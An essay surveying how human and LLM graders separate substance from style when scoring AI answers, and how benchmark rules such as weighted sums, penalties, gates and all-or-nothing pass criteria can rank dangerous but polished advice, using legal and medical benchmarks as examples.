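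## Whether graders can mark substance and style separately

A scheme that gives accuracy 90% of the marks and style 10% works as intended only if the accuracy mark measures accuracy alone. If graders give an answer a higher accuracy mark because it is well written, style counts for more than 10%.

Suppose that 30% of what a grader records as accuracy is really a response to style:

accuracy mark = 0.7 × substance + 0.3 × style

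Style then makes up 37% of the total, its own 10% plus 30% of the other 90%. The table applies this invented figure to two answers about coughs. One is clumsy but complete, while the other is polished but recommends honey without warning that babies under one should not have it.

| Answer | Substance | Style | Total with no leak | Accuracy mark with leak | Total with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
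| Clumsy, complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.815 |
| Polished, warning missing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.874 |

The leak puts the dangerous answer first. Giving accuracy all the weight would not help, because the polished answer now has the higher accuracy mark too. When accuracy has 90% of the weight, a leak of just over 20% is enough to reverse the order of these two answers.

### An early test with deliberately flawed answers

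Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 ways. Some answers contained factual errors, some were about 50 words long instead of 100, and some had an English learner's spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary. The graders, who compared answers in pairs, were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts and two LLM judges, one of them GPT-4. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

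Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Ratings start at 1000, and a lead of 400 points means an answer should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. The first three columns of figures come from a single overall verdict, and the last comes from asking GPT-4 about accuracy alone.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
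| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 794 |
| No factual errors, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |

GPT-4's overall ratings imply that an answer with one minor error would beat a short correct one about 86% of the time. GPT-4 also rated answers with several major errors above error-free answers in poor English. The crowd workers rated answers with major errors above short correct ones. The experts did not, although they too preferred a longer answer with a minor error to a short correct one.

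Some of these preferences are defensible. GPT-4 was prompted to consider the level of detail as well as accuracy, and the minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers. Telling somebody with stress to sleep for ten hours does little harm, and the longer answer may still be more useful. A wrong number in a drug dose could do much more harm, but the prompt didn't specify how much any error should count.

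Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, GPT-4's ratings now slightly favoured the short correct answer, implying a 55% chance that it would beat the longer one with the minor error. On helpfulness, GPT-4 again preferred the longer answer, by 1378 to 1009. Anyone who adds the three marks together therefore still has to decide how much helpfulness should count.

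Separate marking helped the human graders much less. On accuracy, crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as high as short correct ones (963). Experts still rated answers with a minor error (1090) slightly above short correct ones (1040), though that gap could be due to chance.

The last row of the table also suggests that style still affected GPT-4's accuracy ratings. The answers in poor English contained no factual errors, yet GPT-4 rated them less accurate than answers that contained one. Bad grammar may have obscured some of the claims, but the poor English itself was probably part of the reason for the lower ratings.

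### The halo effect

Psychologists have studied the halo effect in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to have an LLM judge consider one criterion at a time.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges for an overall verdict and for verdicts on five criteria. Across the models they compared, the overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the scores for style, 0.88 with those for correctness and 0.11 with those for conciseness. Style may have decided the overall verdict, or the judges may have formed one impression and repeated it for most of the criteria.

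A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more informative, because it changed one feature of the answers at a time. Making one important fact wrong in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a reader can miss one altered fact in a long answer more easily than sarcasm throughout. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also far behind current models.

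In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the halo effect more directly, by calculating how much a grader's marks for different qualities rise and fall together after accounting for the essay's quality and the grader's strictness. The study covered 12 LLM judges and 2,377 school essays. When six of the cheaper judges marked all five qualities in one call, the median remaining correlation was 0.31. Asking about each quality in a separate call reduced it to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

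People do not seem to separate substance from style any better than LLM judges do. On two sets of essays that trained raters had also marked, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unsettled, because an earlier version, which used different essays for people and models, suggested that people were better.

Scoring accuracy and style in separate calls is an easy precaution, but it removes only part of the problem. A judge asked only about accuracy still reads the whole answer, style included, as GPT-4 did in Wu and Aji's study.

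### Confidence, formatting and false authority

Newer AI judges resist some kinds of polish well. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested three models on pairs of answers in which the wrong one had an advantage in presentation. In one set, wrong answers began with phrases such as "It is definitively established that", while correct ones said "It is possible that". In another, wrong answers had headings and typeset equations, while correct ones were plain text. In a third, wrong answers cited invented studies. Each set had 500 pairs, and the table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

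| Judge | Wrong answer sounds confident | Wrong answer is well formatted | Wrong answer cites invented sources | Invented sources, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Tone and formatting rarely misled these judges, at least on questions with clear factual answers. Invented sources misled them much more often. The confidence and citation tests used the same collection of questions, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

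An invented citation is a fault of substance, because it makes a false claim about what supports the answer. But a judge that cannot look up the source can assess only how the citation looks. This is a serious weakness for legal benchmarks, because Linklaters and Allens often found invented cases in the answers they marked.

In the last column, the instructions warned the judge that citations and other signs of authority might sway it. This warning improved results by 12 percentage points for the two larger models and 24 for Gemma. A similar warning about formatting made all three judges very slightly worse. Asking a judge to criticise its own first verdict worked better than a warning for formatting, but less well for citations. Of the 106 mistakes that Claude made about invented sources, self-criticism corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In its critique, Claude often identified the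 citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict to have been unbiased.

The gain from the warning may be partly illusory. In the citation test, the wrong answer was always the one with citations, so a judge that always chose the answer without them would have got every pair right. A legal benchmark needs a judge that rewards real authorities and rejects false ones, and Yin and colleagues did not test whether a judge could do both.

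Instructions do not always work either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier research in which appeals to authority raised scores even when the judge was told to disregard them. It also tested judges that could gather evidence themselves. In one case, the judge confirmed that a program had transferred all 200 rows of a database correctly, then failed the work because of a false criticism attributed to an expert.

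### Length, and what agreement with experts can hide

The effect of length depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five LLM judges preferred padded answers, one preferred the shorter originals, and one was almost neutral. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that harmless padding influenced the best judges tested about a quarter as much as the weakest. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that length also has less influence on judges that reason before answering. Benchmark designers should therefore test the particular judge they use, since a correction designed for a judge that favours padding could penalise complete answers when applied to one that does not.

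Human professionals are not a safe substitute for model graders. The lawyers in JudgmentBench and the law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues tended to prefer longer answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges. It reports that the judges sometimes reward fluency despite factual errors, mistake good organisation for completeness, and take an assertive tone as a sign of credibility. Yet in the 13 studies for which it compared agreement rates, the judges' median agreement with experts was 83%.

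These findings are compatible. If most well-written answers are also correct, a judge that responds partly to style will usually agree with the experts, and will go wrong mainly on well-written wrong answers, which are the most important ones to catch in a safety test. The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. One judge in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

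A single figure for agreement is not enough, because an LLM judge can agree with experts more on some criteria than on others. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that an LLM judge had also marked. The judge's marks correlated fairly strongly with the experts' on whether the verdict was right (0.77), but much less on factual consistency (0.45). Style may not be the cause, but the judge's marks for factual consistency deserve the least trust.

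### Smooth answers with something missing

Omissions are harder to detect than stated errors. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, notes that an answer can sound confidently correct while leaving out medical information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges notice such gaps in clinical notes.

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues released 500 pairs of medical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" write from a recorded consultation. Each pair had a sound note and a copy containing one flaw. In 298 copies they removed a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in the other 202 they added or altered one. The judge read the transcript and scored each note. A judge that could not tell the two versions apart would score the flawed one lower half the time.

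Across eight judge setups, the flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when something was missing (counting ties as half). Telling the judge to check for completeness helped very little. With that instruction and a yes-or-no verdict, judges flagged 40 to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

Fox and colleagues explain that omissions are harder for a judge to catch than added errors because they leave no text in the note to compare with the transcript. They therefore had the judge list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. The best version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The best ordinary scoring method caught only 8.3%, with a similar rate of false alarms. Part of the improvement came from letting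 the model reason at length, which the ordinary judges could not do.

Doctors may not have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. Human review is therefore more even across the two kinds of error, but still unreliable.

Advice to the public is probably a harder case than clinical notes, because there is no transcript to list facts from. A judge reading the polished answer about coughs would have to know already that it should mention babies. A judge that did not know this could give the answer full marks for both substance and style.

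Graders must also decide how much a missing fact matters. When two models graded the severity of the same details without a written scale, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two other models using a written scale reached 0.66, but they graded a different set of details, so the scale may not explain all of the improvement. But two clinicians who applied the scale to separate samples gave the expected grade in 25 of 32 cases and were within one grade in the other seven.

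### Reference answers and DeCE

A reference answer shows the grader what a good answer should contain. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* describes an exam-marking experiment in which the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. Without the rubric, scores rose and judges disagreed more.

Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays, with a model answer and the official marking rules. On the ten essays for which the rules were explicit, all 29 graders gave similar marks. On the other five, the examiners split two to one, and no LLM judge consistently marked as the minority examiner did. When the rules don't cover a point, graders have to rely on their own preferences, which may include preferences about style.

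Thomson Reuters researchers use reference answers more systematically. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, introduced DeCE, short for decomposed criteria-based evaluation, and tested it on American legal questions. An LLM judge calculates two scores:

precision = claims in the answer that the reference supports / all claims in the answer

recall = required points that the answer covers / all required points

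In their example, about expert affidavits in Minnesota malpractice cases, the reference supports four of the answer's six claims, so precision is 0.67. The answer covers three of the four required points, so recall is 0.75. Unsupported claims lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Neither score rewards style, and splitting an answer into separate claims removes much of the polish that might sway a judge. Checking required points one by one also avoids the vague question of whether anything is missing, much like the method that worked for Fox and colleagues.

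DeCE's combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with legal experts' marks. For a judge that saw the same reference answer but gave a single overall score, the correlation was only 0.35. Supplying a reference was therefore not enough to get close agreement with the experts on these open-ended questions.

The comparison somewhat favours DeCE because the experts also marked precision and recall, which DeCE measures and the single score does not. It also covers only 20 questions, each answered by five models, and only one expert marked each answer. The combined score gives recall more weight than precision, so it shows whether advice is complete better than whether it is free of mistakes.

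DeCE also counts a true statement as unsupported if the reference does not contain it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 covered nearly all the required points but had a median precision of about 0.42. Yu and colleagues note that a legal question often has several valid authorities, so some of the claims counted as unsupported may have been correct.

References can be wrong too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinical notes that other researchers use as references, and every one differed materially from its transcript. For DeCE, experts reviewed the criteria a model had drawn from the reference answers, changed about 12% of them, and added a few the model had missed. Looking for missed criteria matters most for safety, because the missing warning about honey would lower recall only if somebody had listed it as a required point.

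DeCE does not measure clarity. A benchmark meant to reward clarity needs a separate test, preferably one that uses different evidence. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to imitations of historical writing, using trained classifiers to mark period style and comparisons with real historical answers to mark content. For advice, a judge with a reference answer could mark substance, and a comprehension test for lay readers could measure clarity.

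### When style changes what an answer says

All of these remedies depend on style and substance being separable, but some changes of wording also change the advice. "You can withhold rent" and "you can probably withhold rent" differ by one word, but one may be right and the other wrong. Fox and colleagues treated this kind of difference as a material error. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the reference note gave this as a definite diagnosis.

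A preference for longer or more confident answers is a bias only when the extra words or certainty add nothing true or useful, which complicates the evidence on bias. Yin and colleagues treated confidence as pure presentation, but a judge could reasonably mark down an answer that uses "it is possible that" to state a settled fact. In *Judging the Judges*, all five judges usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off, as they should have.

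*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools changed writers' intended meaning even when instructed only to correct grammar.

The objection shows that no list of features can settle what counts as style, but marking style and substance separately can still be useful. Graders can count a rewrite as a change of style if it leaves every claim, its degree of certainty and the recommended action unchanged. Otherwise it is a change of substance, even if it only adds "probably".

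Human raters can at least mark substance and style separately when the contrast between them is clear. In *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026), trained raters first chose the better-reasoned of two answers, then marked each for critical thinking and fluency. One flattering reply about a colleague's performance review got 5 out of 5 for fluency but only 2 for critical thinking. But the researchers had written the pairs to bring out this contrast, which will often be less clear in real advice.

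Benchmark designers could use the same distinction to measure leakage by having different graders mark a plain and a polished version of the same answer. If polishing raises the style mark by 0.5 and the accuracy mark by 0.1, the leak is 20%, and a scheme that assigns 10% of the marks to style and 90% to accuracy effectively gives style 28%. An expert would first have to confirm that the two versions give the same advice, because changing "probably" to "certainly" should change the accuracy mark.

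## Weighted sums, penalties and pass rules

Even if graders keep substance and style perfectly separate, a weighted sum of the two scores can rank a dangerous answer first. Suppose a parent asks how to look after an eight-month-old with a cough, and the rubric has five points of substance: offer fluids, let the baby rest, avoid honey, watch for warning signs, and know when to call a doctor. A chatbot's fluent reply gets four right but suggests half a teaspoon of honey at bedtime, so it earns 0.8 for substance and 1.0 for style. A plain reply gets all five right but earns only 0.25 for style. With 75% of the weight on substance, the fluent reply scores 0.85 and the plain one 0.81.

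The two replies tie when the weight on substance is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.2), or about 79%. This is higher than the 48% in the original honey example because the fluent reply now makes four sound points besides its error. A more detailed rubric makes the problem worse. If avoiding honey were one point in 20, the fluent reply would earn 0.95 for substance, and the plain one would win only if substance had more than about 94% of the weight.

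Ignoring style would not solve the problem either, because when graders add up points, several harmless ones can outweigh a dangerous one. A third reply that warns against honey but omits fluids and rest would score 0.6 for substance, below the dangerous reply's 0.8.

### Deducting points for dangerous errors

Rubric designers can deduct points for dangerous content instead of only withholding them. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench does this. HealthBench awards points for desirable behaviour, deducts points for undesirable behaviour, and normalises the total. It sets no minimum, so an answer with enough strengths can make up for a serious fault.

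Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) wanted to prevent well-formatted but dangerous answers from scoring well in *WHBench*, a benchmark of 47 women's health scenarios. An answer gains 6 points if it contains no unsafe advice and loses 5 if it contains any, while a formatting criterion is worth only +2 or −1. *WHBench* converts raw totals, which run from −58 to 92, into percentages by adding 58 and dividing by 150.

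That conversion cancels the minus signs. An answer with unsafe advice scores 11 points lower than one without it, as if the criterion had been worth 11 points with no deduction. WHBench is therefore an ordinary weighted sum in which avoiding unsafe advice has about 7% of the weight and formatting has 2%. The table shows what an otherwise perfect answer would score.

| Criteria failed | Score |
|---|---|
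| Formatting | 98% |
| No unsafe advice | 93% |
| No unsafe advice, no unsafe omission | 87% |
| No unsafe advice, no unsafe omission, correct dosage | 82% |

WHBench labels an answer "correct" if it scores 80% or more, so all four would qualify. But a dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too. If it also got the dosage, the core conclusion and a factual statement wrong, its score would fall to 77%, just below the threshold.

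Maurya and colleagues also report how often each model's answers failed either of the two criteria for unsafe content, and this harm rate is more revealing than the total score. GPT-5.4 came third out of 22 models with a total of 66.8%, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 67.1%. But 47.5% of GPT-5.4's answers failed a harm criterion, compared with 27.0% of Claude's, a difference that a hospital looking only at the totals would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, so these results call for some caution.

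Deductions have more effect in *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which asks AI agents what the medical evidence shows on 65 questions. It compares their answers with recent Cochrane reviews, which summarise the trials on a treatment. An answer can earn 10 to 12 points. It loses 6 for citing a source that the agent made up or never retrieved, and 3 for overclaiming, such as presenting an effect as proven. Gumus divides the remaining points by the positive points available, so the penalties count in full. One made-up source would halve the score of an otherwise perfect 12-point answer. Overstating the certainty of the evidence by two levels would also halve it, because the answer would lose 3 points for overclaiming and miss the 3 points for judging and wording the certainty correctly, and an answer with both faults would score zero.

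A program detects made-up sources by checking the log of the agent's searches, so this penalty does not depend on an LLM judge. That is a considerable advantage, because invented citations often misled the judges that Yin and colleagues tested. Other penalties do depend on a judge. A second judge, from a different model family, agreed with the first on 94% of decisions, but a 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source caused most of the disagreement and changed the agents' ranking. In an early check, the judge also penalized blank answers as refusals on 14 of 30 questions. Gumus stopped this by rewording the penalty. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and physicians are still reviewing them.

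EvidenceAgentBench never scores an answer below zero, so a thoroughly misleading answer scores the same as a refusal. If wrong advice can do more harm than no advice, that floor hides some of the harm. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinicians' queries, applies its limits only to the average, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI systems. Suppose one answer earns −0.5 and another 0.9. Raising the bad answer to zero before averaging gives 0.45, but averaging first keeps the negative score and gives 0.2.

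HealthBench Professional also adjusts each answer's score for length before averaging because, as *InclusionMed* notes, length can influence automated evaluations. Rubrics that mostly award points can also reward length, because each extra paragraph may earn a point and seldom loses one. Adjusting for length makes concision count without a separate style mark, but it can also penalise an answer for being thorough.

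### Gates, caps and all-or-nothing rules

A pass rule is stricter than a deduction because no strength elsewhere can make up for the failure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has two such rules. A solution that fails a "gate", for instance by breaking the project's existing tests, scores zero. If a solution fails a "blocker", a property the task's author considers essential, its score is the weighted sum capped at a value such as 0.60.

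Both rules would work for advice. The table shows how they apply to the three replies about the baby's cough, where dangerous advice triggers both rules. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires a reply to get every point of substance right.

| Reply | Substance | Style | Weighted sum (75% substance) | With a cap of 0.60 | With a gate | Every point required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
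| Fluent, recommends honey | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 | Fail |
| Plain, fully correct | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Pass |
| Readable, forgets fluids and rest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Fail |

The cap and the gate both put the dangerous reply last. The cap works only because it is lower than the incomplete reply's score of 0.65, and a cap of 0.70 would have left the dangerous reply ahead. A gate doesn't require choosing a number. A rule that requires every point to be covered also rejects the dangerous reply, but it equally rejects a reply that only omits fluids and rest.

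Professional examiners have used such rules for people. Until 2020, medical students and graduates seeking a US licence took the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam, in which they interviewed and examined actors playing patients. They had to pass its clinical, communication and spoken English components separately, so a good diagnosis could not make up for a poor explanation, or the reverse. This is a precedent for a minimum standard of clarity, as are the legal and medical duties to explain. For legal exams, Nagl recommends deciding in advance which mistakes are "cardinal errors" for which candidates lose points or get a lower grade, because examiners disagree when the decision is left to them.

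*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires an answer to meet every criterion. Practising US attorneys wrote the benchmark's 413 research questions and listed what each answer must contain, with an average of 9.4 criteria per question. They included only criteria they considered individually necessary and together sufficient for a correct answer. The answer must also pass a source check, which it fails if any link is invalid.

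Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. With partial credit, it would have scored 85.4%. Across 13 models, about 41% of failures involved at least one criterion of the highest importance, such as the central legal conclusion. Drozdov and colleagues point out that many of the other failures were also serious, because the answer missed a controlling case or a particular statute. A further 4.3% of all answers met every criterion but failed the source check. Some of these may have been good advice with a broken link, which would inconvenience a lawyer but not usually harm the client.

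The strict rule also changes which model scores higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned slightly more partial credit than MiniMax-M3 (80.9% against 80.1%) but got fewer answers fully right (23.2% against 29.8%). Longer answers were also more likely to meet every criterion. Some of the extra words evidently supplied required points, so a benchmark that adjusts for length risks penalizing answers for including them.

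Harvey, which supplied the tasks for JudgmentBench, makes the fullest case for all-or-nothing scoring. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe 1,250 tasks in which an AI agent reads a client's files and produces work for a partner to review. In one task, based on the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million, the agent has to find the contract terms that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo on the risks. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria in the rubric, which cover nine legal issues. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the price or emerge after the deal closes.

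The argument for all-or-nothing scoring is most convincing when nobody will check the work. A client who relies on a memo that omits two risks can't tell that they are missing. But a partner who expects gaps may still save several hours by starting from the same memo, so it has partial value when the work is supervised. All-or-nothing scoring therefore measures whether a lawyer could safely delegate the task without review, rather than how much the agent helps.

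All-or-nothing rules also catch only errors someone has written a criterion for. Thomson Reuters (2026), introducing a rival benchmark called CoCoBench, notes that an answer can name the right legal doctrine but misapply it, or cite a real case that does not support the point. If a criterion requires only that the answer mention the doctrine, an answer that misapplies it will still meet the criterion.

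### What all-or-nothing scoring costs

The strict score hides most of what a weak system can do. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks in a July rerun of Harvey's benchmark. The score cannot distinguish between them, although one might have narrowly failed every task and another might have come nowhere near passing any. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* kept partial credit partly for this reason, since pass/fail grading would have put four of the models it tested between 1% and 4%.

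Strong systems are easier to rank, but small differences may still be noise. In the November 2026 results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27.1% of 120 tasks. Muse Ember passed 25.0%, which is 2.5 tasks fewer because Vals AI averages the pass rates of two LLM judges. Gemini met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If it met each one independently with that probability, it would produce a perfect answer to a 57-criterion task only about 12% of the time. Its actual pass rate was higher, probably because its misses tended to cluster in particular tasks or because some tasks had fewer criteria.

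A model that passed no tasks would learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, whether it met 30% of the criteria or 90%. Harvey instead uses a training reward based on the proportion of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes minor criteria count as much as major ones. Harvey's rubrics cover facts, conclusions and citations, but also some formatting choices. A memo that got every risk right but used the wrong format would fail, just like one that missed the largest risk. In a weighted sum, a designer can give a formatting criterion few points to limit its effect, but under an all-or-nothing rule the points make no difference. A designer who adopted such a rule to put correctness first would therefore have to remove every criterion that is only about style.

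A faulty criterion does just as much damage. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met from its private test set before the November results. Each would have lowered a system's score by a point or so under partial credit, but made its task impossible to pass under the all-or-nothing rule. As many as 17 of the 120 tasks could have been affected.

Graders can be too strict even without an all-or-nothing rule. In *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge marked arguments based on Chinese court judgments, using a rubric that the researchers revised twice. A lawyer marked 200 of the same arguments and gave them an average of 75.5 out of 100.

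| Version of the rubric | Judge's average for the 200 answers | Lawyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| Strict regrade | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| Final version | 71.3 | 75.5 |

The initial checklist came closest to the lawyer's average but gave strong models nearly full marks, so it could not separate them. The strict version corrected this by penalising ordinary omissions far more than the lawyer did. In the final version, Han and colleagues gave partial credit for usable analysis and kept strict caps for the worst failures, including unreadable answers and those that argued for the wrong side. The cap on unreadable answers amounts to a minimum standard of clarity.

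A judge can match the lawyer's average and still mark individual answers unreliably. When Han and colleagues pooled two lawyers' marks, the judge's marks on individual case answers correlated at only 0.31 with the pooled marks. Nagl warns that a grader can also rank answers perfectly while marking every one three points too high, which could pass answers that deserve to fail.

### How small grading errors add up

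Grading errors matter much more when one of them can decide the result. Suppose a memo meets all 57 of Harvey's criteria, and a grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer has met. If the errors are independent, the chance that the memo passes is:

0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.56

A perfect memo would therefore fail 44% of the time, but would score 99% on average under partial credit. To keep wrongful failures below 5%, the grader would have to make mistakes on fewer than one criterion in a thousand.

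Real judges make far more mistakes than that. Before using GPT-5.4 as their judge, Drozdov and colleagues compared its decisions on 341 criteria with the majority view of three attorneys. The two differed on 12.6% of the criteria, and the model marked as failed about one in ten of those the attorneys considered met. With nine criteria and independent errors, a perfect answer would pass all nine only about 37% of the time.

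The results for whole answers were much better than this calculation suggests. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys 86.7% of the time on whether an answer passed, close to the 87.9% agreement among the attorneys themselves. Its mistakes probably clustered in certain answers, and an answer that fails several criteria will still fail if the judge overlooks one of the failures. The comparison covered only 45 answers, so it doesn't establish the same result for a rubric with 57 criteria. But it shows that assuming independent errors can exaggerate the problem, and that benchmark designers should check a judge's verdicts on whole answers as well as on single criteria.

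Harvey deals with grading errors by having judges from several model families grade each run and averaging the results. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) used this method for the benchmark's first results, in May 2026, when the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. Averaging reduces the influence of any one judge, but not of mistakes that all the judges make.

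Designers can also reduce the problem by applying the pass rule to fewer criteria. With the same 1% error rate, a two-criterion gate would wrongly fail a perfect answer only 2% of the time. An evaluator of the cough replies could fail any answer that recommended honey or missed an emergency, however many points it earned elsewhere. The other criteria would earn partial credit, so an answer that forgot to mention rest would lose only a few points.

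With two gates, a judge can still wrongly pass dangerous advice. But the result depends on so few decisions that a person with medical training could check them all at a reasonable cost, which would hardly be possible with 57 criteria per answer.

### Requiring a minimum before giving credit

Some evaluators require an answer to meet a certain number of criteria without specifying which ones. In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues pair each of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria and give no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. From the tenth criterion on, credit rises in equal steps:

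score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

| Criteria met | Ordinary percentage | ClinConsensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 29 | 97% | 95% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

The rule is meant to stop answers from earning marks for generic qualities. Across 11 models, answers met 60.2% of the criteria that recur in many cases, such as general communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular patient's medical needs. Averaging the two makes vague answers look better than they are. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of all criteria but scored 32.9% once the minimum applied. In some cases, an answer could reach the minimum on generic criteria alone, but only about 1% of the answers that reached it in those cases lacked any case-specific content.

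Zheng and colleagues chose ten because it was roughly the average for physicians. They had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero, and an all-or-nothing rule would have failed nearly all of them. The physicians may have left out points they considered too obvious to write down, and most of the group were still in training. Even so, their results are a strong argument against requiring every criterion when a rubric lists everything an ideal answer might include. Legal Research Bench avoids this problem, in principle, because its attorneys included only what they considered necessary.

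The minimum does little to stop an answer with one dangerous line from passing. An answer that met 29 criteria and failed the one about a drug interaction would score 95%, the same as if it had instead left out a follow-up appointment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their equally weighted criteria do not reflect how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Their rule is better at rejecting answers with little substance, including fluent ones that could have been written for almost any patient.

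### Reporting the scores separately

Evaluators can also keep the scores for different qualities separate. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They scored 30 models separately on five dimensions, including decision quality, use of evidence in the patient's records, and compliance with safety requirements.

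The separate scores show differences that a total would hide. On treatment questions, GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 for the quality of its decisions and Baichuan-M2-32B scored 69.3, but Baichuan scored higher for its use of evidence, at 90.6 to 82.6. Zhang and colleagues also found that detailed, checklist-like prompts improved the models' decisions but lowered their scores for safety and for avoiding claims that the records did not support. An average alone might have suggested that the prompts made little difference.

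A separate safety score can still mislead if it is an average. The models' overall safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1, but the median model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases when determining how far the cancer had spread. A model that breaks one of five safety requirements in every case will average 80% for safety without giving a single fully safe answer. Evaluators should therefore report the proportion of answers with at least one serious failure, as WHBench does with its harm rate, alongside any average.

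Anyone choosing between systems still has to decide how much each score matters, but can base that decision on a particular use. A cancer centre whose specialists check every recommendation might choose a model that finds more of the relevant evidence, even if it makes worse decisions. A service that sends advice straight to patients should probably reject any model with a high rate of serious failures before comparing the other scores.

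## How the numbers are chosen and whether they change the ranking

Most evaluators combine their marks into one score, which requires deciding whether accuracy should count for, say, 80%, 50% or 20% of it. They have based these weights on what people in the field expect, the purpose of the answer, a language model's suggestions, and the harm an error could do. None of these methods gives a single correct weight. But quite different weights often produce the same ranking, so it is worth checking whether the choice changes the ranking before arguing about it.

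### Custom and consultation

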